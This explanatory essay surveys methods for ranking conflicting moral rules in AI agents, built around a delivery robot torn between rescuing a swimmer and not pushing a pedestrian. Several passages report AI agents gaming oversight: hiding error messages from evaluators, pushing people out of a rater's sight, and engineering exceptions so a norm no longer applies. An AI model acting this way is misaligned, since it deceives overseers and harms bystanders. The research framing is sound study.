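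A judge can learn far more about whether the robot should have waited from a thousand conflicts with 413 rescues than from one drowning. Dargasz similarly proposes using test results as a diagnostic tool that may lead judges to reconsider their own reasoning, rather than as a score for the robot's morality. A judge could then study the totals before ruling on any single case, without seeing how that case ended.

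There may still be reasons to treat the two endings differently. Baron and Hershey separate the quality of a decision from responsibility and punishment, which may reasonably depend on the harm done. If the pedestrian drowns, the robot's owner may owe the family much more than if the pedestrian had stayed dry. But the owner's larger debt doesn't give the robot a reason to choose differently next time.

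### When the judge sees only part of what happened

A judge may also be unable to see everything the robot did. Researchers have studied this problem in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare or rate a system's behaviour and the system learns to do what they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses deliberately simple examples in which an agent carries out tasks in a user's computer terminal and the human evaluator sees only a log file of the output.

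The agent may learn to hide error messages so that the evaluator thinks it did better than it did, which the paper calls *deceptive inflation*. Or it may learn to fill the log with details the user would rather not see, because a suspicious evaluator would otherwise underrate it, which the paper calls *overjustification*. How the agent behaves depends partly on what the evaluator assumes when the log contains no errors. Because these are worked examples from 2024, they show how the incentives arise but not how often current systems act on them.

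The robot's priority order is less vulnerable to this problem. Corrections change the robot's rules directly, and it doesn't choose its actions to win the judge's approval, so it has no incentive to push people where the judge can't see. But it learns nothing from what the judge misses. If the far end of the bridge is out of sight, the robot may keep pushing people there for years without a correction.

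But if the robot learned its skills from human feedback, as Dargasz suggests, a rater who could see only the north shore might reward it for setting off quickly, whether or not it reached anyone. The robot could learn to make a convincing start on a rescue and to do its pushing at the southern end, where the rater couldn't see it.

One remedy, which Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025, is to show raters a simulation of the consequences of following an AI system's advice before asking them to rate the advice. In their user study, models trained on these ratings helped people reach their goals more often than models trained on immediate ratings. The simulation helps when raters can't predict the consequences, but a single simulated outcome could bias them as a real one could.

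In the bridge example, a judge could instead watch a hundred simulated attempts in which the robot rushes and a hundred in which it waits. Luck would mostly average out, and the judge would learn roughly how many more times the robot pushes someone for each additional person it rescues. But the simulation would have to use realistic odds, so somebody would first need to find out how long people survive in that river and how often a pedestrian falls when a robot bumps into them.

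## Letting expected outcomes change which rule comes first

A judge who has watched hundreds of simulated rescues may know how much a one-step wait reduces the swimmer's chances, but the robot can't use that knowledge if the priority between its rules is fixed. Dargasz proposes two remedies but doesn't test them. One relaxes the definition of a rescue, so that a robot can wait for the pedestrian and still count as rescuing the swimmer. The other keeps the definition but makes the priority between the rules depend on the odds of each outcome.

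### The charge of fanaticism

Both remedies respond to an old objection to strict moral rules. Suppose a terrorist has hidden a bomb in a crowded city, and only torture will reveal where it is. A strict duty-based view such as Kant's forbids torture even if thousands of people die, which critics call fanaticism.

Both rankings at the bridge are open to the same objection. A robot that always puts the push rule first will let a dozen swimmers drown rather than knock one pedestrian into shallow water. One that always puts the rescue rule first will knock a dozen pedestrians into deep water for a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching a single swimmer. The problem arises whenever the smallest gain on the top rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it, whether or not the top rule is a prohibition.

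### A rescue that is good enough

*Satisficing* means taking an option that meets a standard instead of looking for the best one. In Dargasz's prototype, only the rescue network's favourite move counts as rescuing. With a threshold $\tau$, every move with good enough prospects counts:

$$T_1^{\text{Rescue}}(s) = \{a : \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{Rescue}} \mid s, a] > \tau\}.$$

The expectation is the robot's estimate of how well the rescue will go if it makes move $a$ now. For the moment, we can treat it as the chance of success.

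Suppose a swimmer must survive three more steps if the robot rushes and four if it waits. The pedestrian will move out of the way after one step, and a collision before then would certainly knock them into the water. If the swimmer's risk of drowning is $p$ per step, the rescue succeeds with probability $(1-p)^3$ if the robot rushes and $(1-p)^4$ if it waits. Also suppose the judge has ranked the rescue rule first and $\tau$ is 0.70.

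| Risk per step | Chance if it rushes | Chance if it waits | Moves that count as rescuing | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.78 | 0.72 | Rushing and waiting | Waits, obeying both rules |
| 9% | 0.75 | 0.69 | Rushing only | Pushes past the pedestrian |
| 12% | 0.68 | 0.60 | None | Gives up the rescue |

At 8 per cent the conflict disappears, because standing idle complies with both rules. At 9 per cent standing idle falls just short of complying with both, so the conflict returns and the robot follows the ranking and goes through the pedestrian.

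The last row shows a defect. No move passes the test, so the robot treats the rescue as impossible, even though an attempt would succeed two times in three. A designer could prevent this by always counting the best available move as a rescue.

The algorithm would need another change. The rescue network currently chooses the robot's move whenever the rescue rule binds, and at 8 per cent the move it ranks highest is still to barge through. Dargasz's proof that the network can't break a constraint in the same scenario assumes that exactly one move counts as rescuing. Once several moves count, the robot needs a policy that picks one that satisfies both rules.

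### What the explanation leaves out

At 8 per cent, the diagram of the robot's reasons would show that it has accepted both duties, while a bystander would see it standing still as somebody drowns. Dargasz worries that such explanations could mislead people and undermine their trust, because the rules and their ranking no longer explain what the robot does. If an engineer raised $\tau$ from 0.70 to 0.75, the robot would push the pedestrian in the same situation, with the same rules in the same order.

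Dargasz calls a number like this an *ethical hyperparameter*, a technical setting that changes how the robot behaves morally. The shield's risk threshold of 0.8 is another. Dargasz argues that programmers shouldn't choose such numbers alone, and that a judge must also be free to set no threshold and demand the fastest rescue.

### Training a robot on ranked objectives

Dargasz suggests training a robot that works this way with *lexicographic* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns several objectives in order of importance. The name comes from the way a dictionary sorts words, using the second letter only when the first letters match. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe algorithms that maximise one reward and then maximise a second without reducing the first. They prove that the algorithms converge on policies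 that respect this order.

On the main map, a strict order might have prevented the pushes if the first reward had measured only whether the swimmer survived. The robot had time to wait, so rushing and waiting would have tied on that reward, and waiting would have scored higher on the second, which was for not pushing. But with the discount factor of 0.9 that Dargasz used, a rescue one step later is worth a tenth less, so rushing scores higher on the first reward. Where swimmers drown at random, waiting always raises the risk that they die before rescue, so rushing and waiting would not tie even without a discount.

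*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) deliberately creates ties by capping the value of every objective except the last at its threshold. At 8 per cent, the robot would compare $\min(0.78, 0.70)$ with $\min(0.72, 0.70)$, find a tie, and wait. At 9 per cent it would compare 0.70 with 0.69 and rush. At 12 per cent it would compare 0.68 with 0.60 and also rush, so it wouldn't give up on the swimmer. This ordering handles the hard case better than the definition of a good-enough rescue that it is supposed to implement. A related paper, *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (2019), leaves out the hard case because it sets a target for every objective and assumes that some option meets them all. At 9 per cent, no option at the bridge does.

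Learning such a policy is harder than defining it. The usual method, thresholded Q-learning, estimates the value of each move for each objective and discards the moves that fall short on the more important ones. Tercan and Prabhu show that it fails when the top objective gives a reward only at the end and the lower one gives the agent no incentive to finish. Rescuing and not pushing have this structure. With discounting, only moves right next to the goal reach the threshold, so the agent pursues the top objective and ignores the other. Without discounting, every move that leaves the goal reachable meets the threshold, so the agent may never reach it.

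Tercan and Prabhu propose adjusting the policy directly with changes that improve the lower objective without harming the higher one. They tried this in a small maze where the agent had to reach an exit and, as a lower priority, avoid bad tiles. Four of ten training runs produced a policy with a 90 per cent success rate.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, object that earlier methods of this kind need thresholds that someone must repeatedly tune to the scale of the rewards. By default, their own method allows no update to sacrifice any of a higher-priority objective. This suits an engineer who wants a vehicle to put avoiding collisions ahead of keeping its speed. In the bridge case, the default would already settle the moral question of how much of the swimmer's chance the robot may give up to spare the pedestrian.

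### Rules that rank other rules

In Horty's *variable-priority default logic*, the agent also reasons about how the rules are ranked. Every default rule gets a name so that other rules can refer to it. Let $d_1$ name the push rule $\delta_1$ and $d_2$ the rescue rule $\delta_2$, and let $d_1 \prec d_2$ mean that the rescue rule outranks the push rule. A default rule can have such a statement as its conclusion, just as it can have "wait" or "rescue".

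A variable-priority theory $\langle W, R \rangle$ has no separate priority order. The background information $W$ contains two axioms about rankings: two rules can't each outrank the other, and rankings carry over along a chain. Each scenario $S$ then implies an order of its own:

$$\delta <_S \delta' \quad \text{if and only if} \quad W \cup \text{Conc}(S) \vdash d \prec d'.$$

A scenario $S$ is proper if it passes the earlier test, $S = \text{Binding}(S)$, when the agent uses this derived order to decide which rules defeat which. Tucker (2018) says in *Variable Priorities and Exclusionary Reasons in Input/Output Logic* that Horty's framework is broader than two rival logics of reasons, partly because it covers reasoning about the relative strength of reasons.

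Horty's example adds three rules to the case of Richard Nixon, the Quaker and Republican. One puts the Quaker rule above the Republican rule, another does the reverse, and a third puts the first of these ranking rules above the second. The only proper scenario then makes Nixon a pacifist.

The same structure would help a robot whose judges contradict each other. If it stores "rescue outranks push" and "push outranks rescue" as two default rules, the axioms prevent any scenario from accepting both. The definitions then give two proper scenarios, one for each judge. The robot would follow one judge or the other, whereas under the published update it loses both duties. If a public body's rulings take precedence over an operator's, a further rule with that ranking can determine which judge the robot follows.

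### The bridge with a variable priority

Let $G$ mean that some move which pushes nobody still leaves a good enough chance of rescue:

$$G := \exists a \in \text{safe}^{\text{Wait}}(s) : \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{Rescue}}}[R_{\text{Rescue}} \mid s, a] > \tau.$$

Two rules then set the ranking:

$$\delta_3 = G \to (d_2 \prec d_1), \qquad \delta_4 = \neg G \to (d_1 \prec d_2).$$

If there is time to wait, the push rule comes first. Otherwise the rescue rule does.

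Dargasz's thesis swaps the two conclusions. In its notation, $d_1 \prec d_2$ puts $\delta_2$ first, which is the rescue rule in its worked bridge example. The rules as printed would therefore make the robot push through when it had time to wait, and hold back when it didn't. The surrounding text describes the intended behaviour correctly. The error may come from the thesis's introduction, which at first numbers the push and rescue rules in the opposite order.

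In the swimmer example with a risk of 8 per cent per step and $\tau = 0.70$, waiting leaves a chance of 0.72, so $G$ holds. The scenario $\{\delta_1, \delta_3\}$ implies that the push rule outranks the rescue rule, so the rescue rule is defeated and the scenario is proper. The scenario $\{\delta_2, \delta_3\}$ fails because $\delta_3$ ranks the rescue rule below the push rule. The robot can't keep the rescue rule by leaving out $\delta_3$ either, since $\delta_3$ would still bind. At 9 per cent, $\neg G$ holds, the only proper scenario is $\{\delta_2, \delta_4\}$, and the robot rushes. It also rushes at 12 per cent, where the robot with the good-enough definition gave up.

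The threshold is now part of a rule that people can read. An engineer could see that the robot waited because it put the chance of a later rescue at 72 per cent and the rules required more than 70. Dargasz says that the rules would then fully account for the robot's actions. This overstates the case, because the 72 per cent estimate still comes from a neural network.

The robot also has to know that $G$ is false before $\delta_4$ applies. Its labels list only the facts that hold, and in this logic a missing label doesn't make a statement false. If a designer forgot to add a label for $\neg G$, the robot would have no ranking at 9 per cent and would choose at random.

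### How a robot can wait too long

When the push rule takes precedence, the rescue rule no longer applies at all, and the delivery policy determines what the robot does. The premise $G$ requires only that a good move *exists*, so the robot may head for its delivery square instead of waiting by the bridge. The good-enough definition avoids this problem by keeping both duties in force.

A pedestrian who sits down on the bridge is a worse problem. The expectation in $G$ assumes that the robot makes one safe move and then follows the rescue policy, which ignores the push rule. If the swimmer has an 8 per cent chance of drowning at each step, the robot calculates that it can wait one step, push through on the next and still have a 72 per cent chance of a rescue. If the swimmer is still alive one step later, the calculation is the same, so the robot waits again. After ten steps, the swimmer has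 had a 57 per cent chance of drowning and the robot is still waiting. It should instead estimate its chances under a policy that never pushes anyone. For a pedestrian who won't move, that estimate is zero, so the rescue rule would take priority immediately.

Dargasz also considers splitting the rescue duty in two, so that no rules about rankings are needed. The duty to rescue people *before they drown* would come first, then the duty not to push, and then the duty to rescue people *as quickly as possible*. If there is time to wait, the first two are compatible and the robot has to obey both, so it can't wander off. The third still covers swimmers who are stuck but in no danger. On the main map, where every swimmer survives for 15 steps, a robot that knew this could apply the order without a threshold. Where swimmers drown at random, no move guarantees a rescue in time, and somebody has to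 decide what chance of rescue is high enough.

### Who supplies the numbers

The judge may not know the odds, so the robot has to estimate them. Its present estimates measure discounted reward, not the chance of success. With a discount factor of 0.9, a rescue that is certain to succeed on the seventh move is worth $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$, while a 60 per cent chance of an immediate rescue is worth 0.60. With a threshold of 0.55, the robot would reject the certain rescue and accept the uncertain one. It therefore needs a separate, undiscounted estimate of the chance of success.

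The robot's estimates also reflect the odds in the place where it trained, so both remedies bring back the risk of overfitting that a fixed ranking avoids. A robot trained on the main map would be far too confident about waiting at a real river. Anyone relying on a threshold of 0.70 would first have to check that rescues the robot rates at 70 per cent succeed about that often.

If the estimates are sound, a judge can set the threshold without knowing how long any particular swimmer will last. Dargasz wants judges to teach thresholds through feedback but does not specify a procedure. Ordinary corrections could help set the threshold. If the robot waits with an estimated chance of 0.72 and the judge objects, the threshold should be at least 0.72. If it rushes when waiting would have left a chance of 0.85 and the judge objects, the threshold should be below 0.85. The robot could then try a threshold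 between the two.

The robot would learn more slowly as its threshold got closer to the right value. Suppose the threshold is off by 0.05 and the chances in different conflicts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only one conflict in twenty would then reveal the error, or about one episode in 450 at the rate of conflicts on the main map. The method also assumes the judge is reacting to the same danger the robot has estimated. If the swimmer looked calm from the shore, the judge's objection is weak evidence about whether a threshold of 0.72 is right.

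The published update couldn't learn this way. "You should have rescued the swimmer, because someone was drowning" contains no number, and the update turns it into a permanent ranking of the rescue rule above the push rule. If the robot stored that ranking in $W$, the ranking would contradict the conclusion of $\delta_3$, which could never bind again, so a single correction would make the robot strict. To avoid this, the judge would need to be able to say that the robot should have gone because waiting left the swimmer too small a chance.

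### Where to draw the line

Rushing raises the swimmer's chance by 6.2 percentage points when the risk is 8 per cent and by 6.8 points when it is 9 per cent. The stakes are almost the same, yet the robot spares the pedestrian in one case and knocks them into the water in the other. Any cut-off will treat some nearly identical cases differently, which is tolerable if the cut-off is in roughly the right place.

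The threshold does worse when the swimmer is unlikely to be saved either way. At a risk of 60 per cent per step, rushing succeeds 6.4 per cent of the time and waiting 2.6 per cent. Both are below the threshold of 0.70, so the robot pushes the pedestrian to improve the swimmer's chance by less than 4 percentage points, although it earlier refused to do so for more than 6. This happens because the threshold measures the swimmer's chance after waiting, not how much waiting reduces it.

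Tercan and Prabhu distinguish a *threshold*, such as arriving within 30 minutes, from a *slack*, such as taking at most 20 per cent longer than the fastest route. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) uses slack in planning by keeping the actions that come very close to the best result on the top objective, then choosing among them by the next objective. With a slack of 6.5 points, the robot would wait at 8 per cent, rush at 9 per cent and wait at 60 per cent.

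Slack shouldn't define what counts as rescuing, though. At 60 per cent, ignoring the swimmer is only 6.4 points worse than rushing, so delivering the package would count as a rescue. Slack works better in the premise of $\delta_3$, where it would put the push rule first whenever waiting lowers the chance of saving the swimmer by less than 6.5 points. This means accepting about fifteen pushes to save one more swimmer. A judge could form a view on that trade-off more easily than on a success rate of 70 per cent.

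Some judges will refuse to name a number. In the variable-priority version, their strict rankings correspond to extreme values of $\tau$. If $\tau$ is 1, no chance can exceed it and the rescue rule always wins. If $\tau$ is below 0, the push rule wins whenever the robot has a safe move. A follower of Kant would reject this description, since on that view the prohibition on pushing doesn't come from weighing chances, but the robot would still let a dozen people drown to keep one pedestrian dry.

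## Learning weights or general principles from judged cases

A judge who refuses to name a threshold can usually still say what the robot should have done in a particular case. Several research groups have tried to infer a general policy for conflicts from such verdicts. Some look for a principle that fits all the verdicts, and others look for weights that would reproduce them.

### A principle that fits the verdicts

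Ross listed duties without saying how to choose between them. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted to fill that gap. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that advises on a single medical dilemma. A healthcare worker has recommended a treatment, and a competent adult patient has refused it. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

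The choice involves three duties: preventing harm, improving the patient's life and respecting the patient's autonomy. An ethicist scores each option on each duty, from −2 (a serious violation) to 2 (the fullest satisfaction), and then says which option is right. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores 2 for autonomy, accepting a less autonomous one scores 1, and trying again scores −1. The program subtracts the wrong option's scores from the right option's.

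| What the patient refuses, and why | Right option | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-held religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| A drug that would ease a virus's symptoms, because of a false rumour | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
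| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, because of what the doctor takes to be depression | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

MedEthEx learns from these differences by *inductive logic programming*, a search for logical rules that hold for every positive example and for no negative one. The four patients are the positive examples, and the same four with the options swapped are the negative ones. Write $\Delta h$, $\Delta b$ and $\Delta a$ for the differences in harm prevention, benefit and autonomy. The program prefers an option if any one of these lines is true of it:

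$$\Delta a \ge 3$$

$$\Delta h \ge -1,\quad \Delta b \ge -3,\quad \Delta a \ge -1$$

$$\Delta h \ge 1,\quad \Delta a \ge -2$$

$$\Delta b \ge 3,\quad \Delta a \ge -2$$

In words, the worker should try again if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and if accepting it would allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

The principle decides all 18 possible combinations of scores in the dilemma. The worker accepts all nine of the fully autonomous refusals but only two of the other nine. For example, suppose a new patient refuses because of a mistaken belief and risks some harm, with no other benefit at stake. The differences in favour of trying again are 2, 0 and −2. These satisfy the line that begins with $\Delta h \ge 1$, so the worker tries again.

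Anderson and colleagues rejected the simpler method of giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the weighted scores. Two of their patients show that it fails. Let $h$, $b$ and $a$ be positive weights for the three duties. Accepting the religious patient's refusal requires $3a > 4h + 4b$. Trying again with the cancer patient requires $2h + 2b > 2a$, which means that $4h + 4b > 4a$. Together these require $3a > 4a$, which is impossible. The method fails partly because the scale puts only one point between a fully autonomous refusal and a confused one, a difference the ethicist treats as decisive.

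The bridge robot's update could learn the same principle from the same four patients. Suppose an agent handles each of them wrongly, starting with the virus patient and ending with the religious one. The judge's corrections cite the virus patient's refusal, the harm to the cancer patient, the large benefit of the surgery and the religious patient's full autonomy. The agent ends up with

$$(\text{refusal} \to \text{accept}) < (\text{harm} \to \text{try again}) < (\text{full autonomy} \to \text{accept}),$$

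and with a rule about large benefits that sits between the same two rules as the one about harm. This order gives the same answer as MedEthEx in all 18 cases. (If the religious patient came first, the agent would need at least one more correction.)

The judge's reason identifies the decisive fact, so the search is unnecessary. But the robot's designer must decide beforehand what counts as a large benefit, whereas MedEthEx derived that cut-off from the ethicist's scores. Both methods leave the hardest part, establishing the facts, to a person. The doctor is convinced that depression lies behind the refusal of surgery, but neither the principle nor the ranking provides a way to check this.

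### GenEth and the ethicists

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extends the method to dilemmas whose relevant features nobody has listed in advance. An ethicist enters one case at a time and names its features. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program detects the contradiction and prompts the ethicist, who has to add a feature that separates the cases or use a finer scale. In the bridge robot, by contrast, contradictory verdicts cancel both duties.

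In one example, a car must decide whether to take control from its driver. For instance, a driver who is speeding to a hospital should keep control, but one who is far over the limit for no apparent reason should not. From six such cases, GenEth derived a principle with five clauses. Under one clause, an option is preferable if it does better at keeping the car in its lane, and under another, if it does better at preventing harm to people.

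If the driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, taking control would keep the car in its lane and leaving the driver alone would save the child, so the principle ranks each option above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything about driving. Adding the swerving case would make the program revise the clause about lanes, but somebody has to think of it first, because the principle fits all six existing cases and they don't reveal the problem.

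To test GenEth's principles, five ethicists answered 28 questions about medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and driving. They gave the same answer as the program 123 times out of 140, or 88 per cent. This figure makes the program look better than it should, because about 60 per cent of the questions were cases it had learned from, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent. A majority agreed with the program on every question, and refusals of treatment caused the most disagreement. This small test from 2014 is better evidence that ethicists often agree about such cases than that the program handles new ones well.

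Anderson and Anderson hold that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. That would exclude the bridge case. Foot would have told the robot to stop, but Dargasz's judge told it to go, so GenEth would have no agreed verdict to learn from.

### Adding up reasons

In a strict ranking, minor reasons can never add up to a major one. Alcaraz and colleagues allow for this by giving each reason a numerical weight. In their example, you have a piece of cake in front of you. You promised your mother that you would eat it, and you would enjoy it, but your niece is sitting next to you and is hungry. The promise and your enjoyment each have a weight of 2, and her hunger has a weight of 3. Her hunger outweighs either of your reasons alone, but not both together:

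$$2 < 3, \qquad 2 + 2 > 3.$$

A ranking that matches the one-to-one comparisons puts her hunger above both the promise and your enjoyment. Her hunger then defeats the two combined, and would still defeat them if a hundred more reasons of the same kind were added. With these weights in the bridge case, one pedestrian (weight 3) would outweigh one swimmer (weight 2), but not two swimmers.

A ranking can reproduce this with an extra rule, "if you promised to eat it and would enjoy it, eat it", placed above the rule about hunger. But it can need many such rules to cover every combination of reasons. Suppose ten minor reasons each have a weight of 2, and any three of them outweigh a major reason with a weight of 5. The ranking needs 120 extra rules, one for each group of three, while the weighted model needs only eleven weights.

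In the full model, a reason can count for or against an option, and other facts can change its weight. An *undercutter* reduces the weight to zero, an *attenuator* lowers it, and an *amplifier* raises it. For each option, the agent adds up the weights of the reasons for it and subtracts those against it. It may choose any option with the highest total.

The complete example has two more reasons. Your niece would enjoy the cake too (2), but she stole a toy, which is a reason of weight 3 against rewarding her. Eating the cake yourself gets $2 + 2 = 4$ and giving it away gets $3 + 2 - 3 = 2$, so you should eat it. Then your mother releases you from the promise, and your niece sincerely regrets the theft. The release undercuts the promise, and the regret lowers the weight of the reason against giving from 3 to 1. Eating now gets 2 and giving gets $3 + 2 - 1 = 4$, so you should give her the cake.

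Undercutters would help the robot handle the case of the lifeguard who waves it past. With attenuators, weights could work for the four medical patients, since a patient's false belief or depression could lower the weight of their refusal. But adding weights assumes the reasons are separate. Your niece's hunger is part of why she would enjoy the cake, so counting both her hunger and her enjoyment may exaggerate her claim.

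Alcaraz and colleagues assume that somebody has already drawn a graph showing which facts bear on which options and on which other reasons. They then learn the weights with a *genetic algorithm*, which imitates natural selection. The algorithm starts with ten lists of weights and counts how many known verdicts each list reproduces. It keeps and recombines the better lists, changes some weights at random, and repeats this for 100 rounds.

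To test the method, they generated a random graph with made-up weights, computed the verdicts for 500 artificial cases with five options each, and then hid the weights. The algorithm learned from 200 of the cases and predicted the verdicts in the other 300. It got 90 to 95 per cent right with 50 reasons and modifiers in the graph, depending on the formula for combining weights, and more than 80 per cent right with 100.

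Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent even when each training verdict had a 40 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one. This is a large advantage over the robot's update, in which one mistaken correction can establish the wrong ranking. But a judge's errors may not cancel out as random errors tend to. If judges blame the robot whenever somebody drowns, their verdicts will all push the weights in the same direction.

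Much of the accuracy came from the graph, so whoever draws it has already done much of the moral reasoning. With every weight set at 2.5, the model still got between 62 and 73 per cent of the verdicts right. Alcaraz and colleagues say learning the weights added another 30 to 40 percentage points, but their own figures give 22 to 28. The experiments also involved no human judges, and the verdicts came from the same kind of model that had to predict them.

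### Verdicts as rewards

Chaput's *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* uses programs as judges and converts their verdicts into rewards. The learners are simulated households, offices and a school that share a small electricity grid and decide how much energy to use, store, buy and give away. Each of four judges represents one value: a secure supply, affordability, fairness between the learners, or environmental sustainability.

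In the simpler version, a judge marks each part of an action as moral, immoral or neutral. The action's score is the number of moral marks divided by the total number of moral and immoral marks. Suppose one judge gives one moral mark and two neutral ones, for a score of 1, and another gives one moral mark and two immoral ones, for a score of ⅓. The learner receives the average, ⅔.

The learner would also receive ⅔ if both judges had given that score, so the combined score doesn't show that they disagreed. Chaput acknowledges that combining the scores settles dilemmas in advance and prevents the learner from recognising them.

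Combining the scores would not settle the dilemma at the bridge. A judge for the rule against pushing would give 1 for waiting and 0 for pushing through, and a judge for the rescue rule would do the opposite, so both actions would average 0.5. Chaput also tried passing on only the lowest score, to make the learner work on its weakest value, but here both actions would get 0. Either way, whether the robot went to the swimmer would depend on the delivery reward.

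Another problem is that cut-offs in the judges' rules can discourage improvement. If a rule allows a household to use up to 10 per cent more energy than average, a household that cuts its excess from 20 to 12 per cent gets no credit and may stop trying.

In Chaput's other version, the judges reason with arguments that can attack one another. If a household learns to hoard energy to earn credit for giving it away at the next step, a designer who notices this can add an argument that cancels the credit after hoarding. Learners with these judges scored above 0.9 in every set-up, while the simpler judge for fairness gave scores of only about 0.5. But the scores were average rewards from the judges themselves, so they measure how well the learners met the judges' criteria, and a badly written judge could give equally high scores.

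Chaput next sent each learner all the scores separately. The learner can then detect a conflict between two values and settle it according to its own user's preferences, which may differ between households.

### Rankings that a designer sets

Other researchers have a designer write down the norms instead of using judged cases. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built a normative supervisor that connects a learned policy to *deontic logic*, the logic of obligations, permissions and prohibitions. The supervisor is meant to handle situations where no action complies with every norm, and to justify its judgements transparently. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), it also checks the agent's actions during training and punishes violations. Avoiding punishment is a separate objective from earning reward, and the method works whatever the size of the punishment.

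A related method is named after the *restraining bolt*, a science-fiction device that keeps robots obedient. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) describe an outside authority that imposes rules on an agent about how events may unfold over time. The authority can use features of the world that the agent doesn't have. They show that, under general conditions, the agent can still learn to follow the rules as far as possible.

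*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapts this to social, legal and ethical norms by penalising violations. This version can express exceptions and *contrary-to-duty obligations*, which arise when an agent has broken another obligation. For example, a robot that knocks somebody into the water acquires a duty to pull that person out, which the bridge robot does not have.

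But designers had to find the size of each penalty by trial and error, which made it hard to enforce a ranking of norms. Any change to the norms also meant retraining the agent. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) addresses these problems with *ordered normative restraining bolts*, which treat each norm as a separate objective. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) summarises one of the paper's proofs, which shows that an agent that learns optimal behaviour will minimise violations over time if the norms don't conflict.

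This guarantee is stronger than any the judge-taught robot offers, but it applies only to optimal behaviour. It would not have prevented the pushes that Dargasz's robot made when its bridge-guarding network misjudged an unfamiliar position. The condition about conflicts also excludes the bridge dilemma, where the agent depends on the designer having ranked the two norms correctly.

A benchmark from 2026 shows how hard it can be to make a learner follow a ranking, even when the designer has specified it completely. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, built 98 small simulations of trolley problems and ranked the norms in each. They turn a ranking into weights by giving the lowest norm a weight of 1 and working upwards:

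$$w_{i-1} = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ge i} w_j\Big),$$

where norm 1 is the highest and $\beta$ is the smallest difference in compliance that the designer cares about. With $\beta = 0.01$, the second-lowest norm has a weight of 200 and the one above it 20,200. This is not quite a strict ranking. With weights of 200 and 1, breaking the higher norm in up to 0.5 per cent of cases is worth it if that fully satisfies the lower one.

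The agent that did best subtracted the weighted norm violations from its reward. It had the highest score in all 14 comparisons that Rosen and colleagues report, ahead of methods designed to keep violations below a limit. But in the standard footbridge case, it scored 0.889 under a ranking that puts avoiding direct personal harm first. The highest-ranked norm has nearly all the weight, so the agent broke that norm in roughly one run in nine. Some of the high scores were also easy to reach. In a scenario where the best agent scored 0.996, an agent that moved at random scored 0.955.

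Rosen and colleagues also point out that a strict order can't represent a tragic dilemma, in which two norms have equal force. The bridge robot can represent one by leaving the two rules unranked.

### When exceptions become loopholes

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, combines argument-based judges with an agent like Neufeld's, which gives compliance priority over reward. Stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and the police supply arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. Writing out every exception by hand would take too long, so Alcaraz also presents an algorithm that extracts them from data.

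Exceptions give the agent a new way to cheat, which Alcaraz calls *norm avoidance*. The agent brings about circumstances in which a norm no longer applies, instead of breaking it. Suppose the push rule gives way whenever somebody is drowning. A robot that wants to cross an occupied bridge quickly could then gain by first getting someone into the water. The exception would cover every push after that, and a record of the robot's violations might show none.

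Alcaraz defines the problem formally and proposes ways to reduce it. The risk is greatest when the agent learns from rewards and penalties, because it can learn that creating an exception increases its reward. A priority order by itself creates no such incentive, but a delivery policy trained under the order might learn to create exceptions.

### Cases, exceptions and explanations

The methods ask for very different amounts of judging:

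| Method | Cases it needs | How it handles an exception | Explanation of a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's corrections | One mistake for each pair of rules, fewer where one ranking implies another | A new rule that cites a further fact | The winning rule and the fact that triggered it |
| MedEthEx and GenEth | Four for the medical dilemma, six for the driving example | A new clause, feature or finer scale | The clause that applied and the cases it came from |
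| Weights of reasons | 200 in the tests | Undercutters, attenuators and amplifiers in the graph | The total for each option |
| Judging agents | A verdict on every step of training | A new rule or argument for the judge | The judges' reasons for the reward |
| Ordered restraining bolts | None, since the designer supplies the norms | An exception in the norm itself | The norm that the agent kept or broke |

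The numbers of cases come from problems of different sizes. For two reasons and one conflict, a single verdict is enough to learn either a ranking or a suitable pair of weights. With fifty rules, learning a ranking from corrections is much less efficient. The transitive closure fills in many pairs, but it can't order two neighbours in the final ranking, so the judge has to correct the robot on all 49 neighbouring pairs. If every pair is equally likely to conflict and the robot guesses right half the time, completing the ranking takes about 11,000 conflicts on average. Most of the ranking would be in place much sooner, and many pairs may never conflict. With weights, by contrast, every case in which a reason appears provides information about its weight.

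Corrections and GenEth's clauses give the most useful explanations, because a critic can dispute the fact or earlier case they rest on. A total of 4 against 3 shows what was counted, but not why your niece's hunger has a weight of 3. Multiplying all the weights in the cake example by ten would produce the same verdicts. With judging agents and restraining bolts, an engineer can see why an action was penalized, but the policy that chose the action may still be a neural network.

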